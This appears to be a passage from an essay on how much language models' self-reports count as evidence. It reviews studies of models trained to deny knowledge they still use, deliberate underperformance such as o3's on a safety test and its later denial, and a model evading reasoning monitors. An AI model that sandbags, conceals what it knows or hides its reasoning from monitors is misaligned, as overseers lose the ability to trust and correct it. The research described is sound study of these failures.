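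Being ready to say "Texas" is different from being ready to say "I am thinking about Texas". A model that is working out the capital of the state containing Dallas may have Texas in its J-space and say so, but it would be making a statement about where Dallas is. The lens finds what a model can talk about, and most of that may be the world. To show that the model also recognises the representation as its own, we would have to change the representation and find that a self-report changed to match. We would also have to rule out the explanation that the model had simply become more likely to say "Texas".

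## How much should a language model's self-reports count?

A model that can sometimes detect an injected thought may still say many things about itself that do not depend on its internal states. To decide how much a self-report should count, we need to know what else could have produced it.

### A walk by the river

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked OLMo 2, a model with about a billion parameters, to write a diary entry as itself. In 24 of 25 attempts, it described a human day, with activities such as a walk by a river or a jog through a park. The simplest explanation is that it had learned what diaries are like from people's diaries. When she asked for the diary of a fictional AI, about half the entries had something to do with AI, so the model could write differently.

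Developers also train models to describe themselves in particular ways. The developers of OLMo 2 published each stage of its training, so Šekrst could look for the source of its stock phrases. "I don't have personal opinions" occurs about 224 times per billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the example conversations used to train the model as an assistant, compared with about 0.04 times per billion in a collection of text much like the one it was first trained on. The probability the model gave to "feelings" as the next word after "As an AI language model, I don't have" was 0.1% before it was trained on these conversations and 25% afterwards.

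In the next stage, the developers trained the model to give answers that annotators preferred. When Šekrst then asked it directly about its inner life, it claimed to have one 12% of the time, down from 25%. Annotators choose between answers without being able to check what state the model is in, so this training would have encouraged the model's denials even if some of them were false.

Training can also encourage a model to affirm mental states. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 67 models before and after the training that makes them assistants. In 62 of them, agreement with warm statements such as "even little things can make me happy" rose after this training. Some of the change may come from the question format, which differed between the two versions. Agreement with statements about distress and loss of control showed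 no such general trend, but in one model it fell from 0.47 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The wording of a question also affects a model's self-reports. OLMo 2 denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question. When Šekrst told it to ignore its guidelines, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25. When asked for one word without hedging, it denied being conscious 15 times and said it was conscious 9 times.

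When a prompt told the model that it had no inner life, the model also tended to agree, denying that it had one 92% of the time, compared with 59% when the question came alone. But it did not adopt every view it was offered. When Šekrst told it that a researcher thought it had experiences and asked whether the researcher was right, it did not agree in any of 25 attempts.

Giving a model a character to play can also change its answers. Plisiecki and colleagues took an earlier group of models and looked at the quarter that were least willing to attribute distress to themselves. These models' average agreement with statements about distress was 0.19 when they answered as themselves and 0.47 when they answered as a typical person.

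Šekrst's figures come from a small model, and she admits that larger ones with more training may behave differently. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which covers 115 models, argues that the major developers all train their models to deny consciousness. It adds that a model trained to disclaim preferences it plainly shows has learned to report unreliably, so we have no reason to trust its reports about its intentions either. I think Šekrst is right not to go that far. A model trained to give a set answer on one subject may still report accurately on others, so we would have to test its reports on each subject separately.

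### The same answer either way

Suppose a model says "I don't have personal opinions" 95% of the time, whether or not it has any. The sentence is then no evidence either way. The model's other answers are no evidence either, because it gives them 5% of the time in both cases. The same reasoning applies to a model that developers have trained to say it does have opinions.

Šekrst agrees that people also learn to talk about their minds by copying others, but argues that we have independent evidence that people's reports depend on their states. A child learns the words "it hurts" from her parents, but says them far more often when she has fallen over than when she hasn't. Šekrst knows of no such evidence for the models she studied.

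Researchers can test whether a model's self-reports depend on its states by giving it a new state and comparing it with a version that lacks that state. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) implanted random preferences in GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, a method Atkinson and colleagues later built on. The preference weights the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 for the larger model and 0.50 for the smaller. When the original models were asked the same questions, their reports correlated with the implanted weights at only 0.10 and −0.01. The reports therefore depended largely on what the researchers had implanted.

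A correlation between a model's reports and its preferences doesn't give us a likelihood ratio, but a hypothetical example shows how much evidence a report could provide. Suppose a model reports a strong preference for quiet flats 60% of the time if it has one and 2% of the time if it doesn't. If we initially thought the preference 50% likely, the report would raise that to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.02), or about 97%. These rates are much harder to estimate for a belief that the model acquired in ordinary training, because there is usually no otherwise identical model without the belief to compare it with.

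### Whose behaviour is it describing?

A report may also be accurate because it is true of most models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine kinds of test. In one, a user objects to a correct answer, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons it in each academic subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would not abandon a correct answer in any subject, but it did, more often in some subjects than in others.

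Across all the tests, the correlation between models' predictions and their behaviour averaged only 0.04 when the models saw just a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact questions. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on the same questions, the answers predicted the models' behaviour at least as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The average of what other models said about themselves had a higher correlation, at 0.35.

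Like the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, the models seem to apply a general theory to themselves, in this case a rough theory of AI assistants. The one consistent difference between asking about "you" and asking about AI agents in general was on tests of harmful behaviour, where models that had only a description of the situation predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves.

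These predictions are about how a model tends to behave, and a model might know what it believes about Paris without knowing how often it defers to users. Still, they are another reason to compare a model's self-reports with other models' answers, as Song and colleagues did.

### Denying what one still uses

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. They gave Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, 500 examples of questions and answers about subjects such as health and lifestyle. The answers always suited a woman in one version and a man in another, but never stated the user's gender. Other examples taught the model not to reveal what it had learned.

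The model then used the information to answer new questions, doing about as well as the original model did when the researchers told it the user's gender outright. But when a user asked "Just between us, what's my gender?", it replied that it had no information. When the researchers checked which words the middle of the network was making more likely during such a reply, they sometimes found words related to women.

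A model that lacked the information would also deny having it, so this model's denial is almost no evidence that it doesn't know. Its answers to other questions are much better evidence that it does. The researchers also bypassed the denial by beginning the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and letting it continue. Using these continuations, a second model identified the gender more than 90% of the time.

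The information affects the model's advice on many subjects, so it is less isolated than the tag rule. The model cannot report it because training blocks the report, and beginning the reply for the model seems to remove the block. Stich allowed for such obstructions, so his test of access gives us little reason to deny that the information is a belief.

Looking inside the model can also mislead. Cywiński and colleagues trained another model to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever saying it. When a user asked for the word directly, the model could refuse without drawing on it, so its activations often showed no sign of the word. An investigator who examined one refusal and found nothing would have been wrong to conclude that the model didn't know the word.

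The researchers created these secrets deliberately, but models have concealed things in other settings. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case where OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it.

### Can training make the reports accurate?

Developers could try to train models to describe themselves correctly. Plunkett and colleagues had models that had learned the preferences of various characters. They gave the models examples of accurate reports for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The correlation between reports and choices rose from 0.54 to 0.74 in one model and from 0.50 to 0.75 in the other. The researchers say the training also improved reports about preferences the models already had.

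Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to teach models to report a much wider range of behaviour. They made hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known habit, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small set of extra weights, the adapter, that made each version describe its own habit, and attached it to models with habits it had not been trained on.

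One test used 56 models that other researchers had trained to behave badly and not to confess. An AI investigator made ten guesses about each model's hidden behaviour. With the adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool.

The adapter did much worse with habits the model already had before the adapter was trained. With the adapter, the model reported two such habits only 8% and 10% of the time, up from 0% without it. When the researchers added the same habits after training the adapter, the model reported them 22% and 26% of the time. With the adapter, the model also often reported habits it did not have, usually ones from the adapter's training.

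A test on two models that deliberately underperformed shows how these errors affect a report's value. With the adapter, these models described some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their answers. Badly behaved models that did not deliberately underperform gave similar descriptions in 15.8% of theirs. If the initial probability that a model is deliberately underperforming is 50%, one such report raises it to 0.330/(0.330 + 0.158), or about 68%. If the initial probability is 10%, the report raises it to only about 19%.

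Another model had learned dozens of habits that all served the hidden aim of exploiting biases in a program that scores answers during training. Its self-reports covered 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but did not include the aim in either case. This matters for attributing beliefs because we often want to know what explains a pattern of behaviour we can already see.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out information already available inside the model. In a smaller model, adding a single learned pattern to the activations at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. But the adapter might also work like a probe that writes sentences, reading the model's states as an outside observer could. Its reports could then be useful even if the model does not recognize its own states from the inside. The researchers do not claim to have shown introspection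 in a strict sense. Atkinson and colleagues cite a result that counts against the outside-observer interpretation: training a model to explain itself takes significantly less data than training a different model to explain it.

Training a model to report its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own past behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions about themselves, but the improvement did not extend broadly to other kinds of behaviour. The models also began to behave differently, so their reports partly described how they had behaved before the training.

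So the accuracy of self-reports extends somewhat beyond the training examples, mostly to states that researchers implanted in similar ways. None of these studies tested whether a model could report its ordinary beliefs about the world, and how strongly it holds them, better than an observer could. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) recommends checking such self-descriptions with more rigorous methods whenever the stakes are high.

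### Reasoning in writing

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Most of it is about the problem rather than the model. But people read it as an account of how the model reached its answer, so they use it as a self-report.

A model's chain of thought has one advantage over the explanation that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave after adding 36 and 59. The model reads its chain of thought as it continues, so what it has written can affect the answer. But the model also does much of its computation between one word and the next, and it may leave out whatever decided the answer. Cywiński and colleagues cite work by Yanda Chen and others (2025) on models that exploited information they had received by accident, such as leaked tests for coding problems, without disclosing it.

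Developers rely on this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, but it may be getting less useful for that. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledged that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection in sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation as calling the change a "substantial decrease".

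OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to hide something, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. It found no evidence that Astra conceals messages in ordinary-looking text. The findings also do not directly measure how closely the model's written reasoning reflects its computation. A model might write down every step that mattered in a calculation and still leave out its plan to fail the test.

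How much we can conclude from innocent-looking reasoning depends on how often a model's reasoning reveals its plans. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model is planning to fail a test, and that a model without such a plan never appears to have one. If a model with the plan reveals it in its reasoning 90% of the time, finding no sign of it lowers the probability to about 1%. If the model reveals it only half the time, the probability falls only to about 5%. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their reasoning.

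Future models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra alarmed several safety experts. A looped transformer passes its activations through some of the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it produces a word. The experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

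### One belief, four outcomes

Suppose we suspect that someone has trained a model on the false documents about cakes, and we want to know whether it believes that people usually bake cakes at 450°F. We ask it and also run an internal test, such as a probe combined with changes to the model's activations. If its answers include both "Cakes bake at 450°F" and "I believe that cakes bake at 450°F", we should count them as one piece of evidence.

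To see how the two kinds of evidence combine, suppose we have tried both on versions of the model with and without the belief. The model says that it believes the claim 70% of the time if it does and 30% of the time if it doesn't. The internal test is positive 90% of the time with the belief and 10% of the time without it. If we start from 50% and the two make their mistakes independently, there are four possible results:

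| Does the model say it believes the claim? | Internal test | Probability that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Positive | 95% |
| No | Negative | 5% |
| No | Positive | 79% |
| Yes | Negative | 21% |

The model's answer and the probe may not make mistakes independently. For instance, repeated exposure to the claim might make it seem familiar, which could affect both. If developers have trained the model to say that it has no beliefs, we should ignore its answer and rely on the probe, which would leave us at 90% or 10%, depending on its result.

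When the model reports the belief and the internal test supports the report, we should attribute the belief, provided the model also uses 450°F in other work, such as writing code for an oven. We could then alter the state that seems to carry the belief. If the code changes but the self-report doesn't, the report probably had some other source. We should then stop counting the report as evidence, though the other evidence may still be enough to attribute the belief.

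If the self-report and the internal test are both negative, the model probably lacks the belief. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, found that models consistently denied being sentient, and that classifiers trained to detect their underlying beliefs gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. This is some evidence that the models do not believe they are sentient, but whether they are sentient is a separate question. In the cake case, we should check that our internal test detects the belief in a version of the model known to have it. We should also repeat the test while the model is writing a recipe, since the model might not use the belief when denying it.

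A model that denies the belief despite a positive internal test may be like the one that concealed the user's gender. We should attribute the belief if the information guides the model in several tasks. If the information affects only one narrow task, we should say that the model stores it, as speakers may store the tag rule. The probe might also be reacting to the 450°F in our question, so we should next give the model tasks that don't mention a temperature. We should also run the internal test on the model as it was before the suspected training. Cywiński and colleagues made this comparison and found that examining the original model generally did not help identify the secret.

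If the model says yes but the internal test finds nothing, we should for now attribute only a readiness to say yes. The model may be agreeing with something in the prompt or playing a part. We can ask for the oven code again in a new conversation, without hinting at what we expect. If the code still uses 450°F, and so does everything else the model writes about baking, the internal test has probably missed the belief, as the probes in Slocum and colleagues' stricter test may have done. If the code sets the oven to 350°F, the model was probably just agreeing with us.
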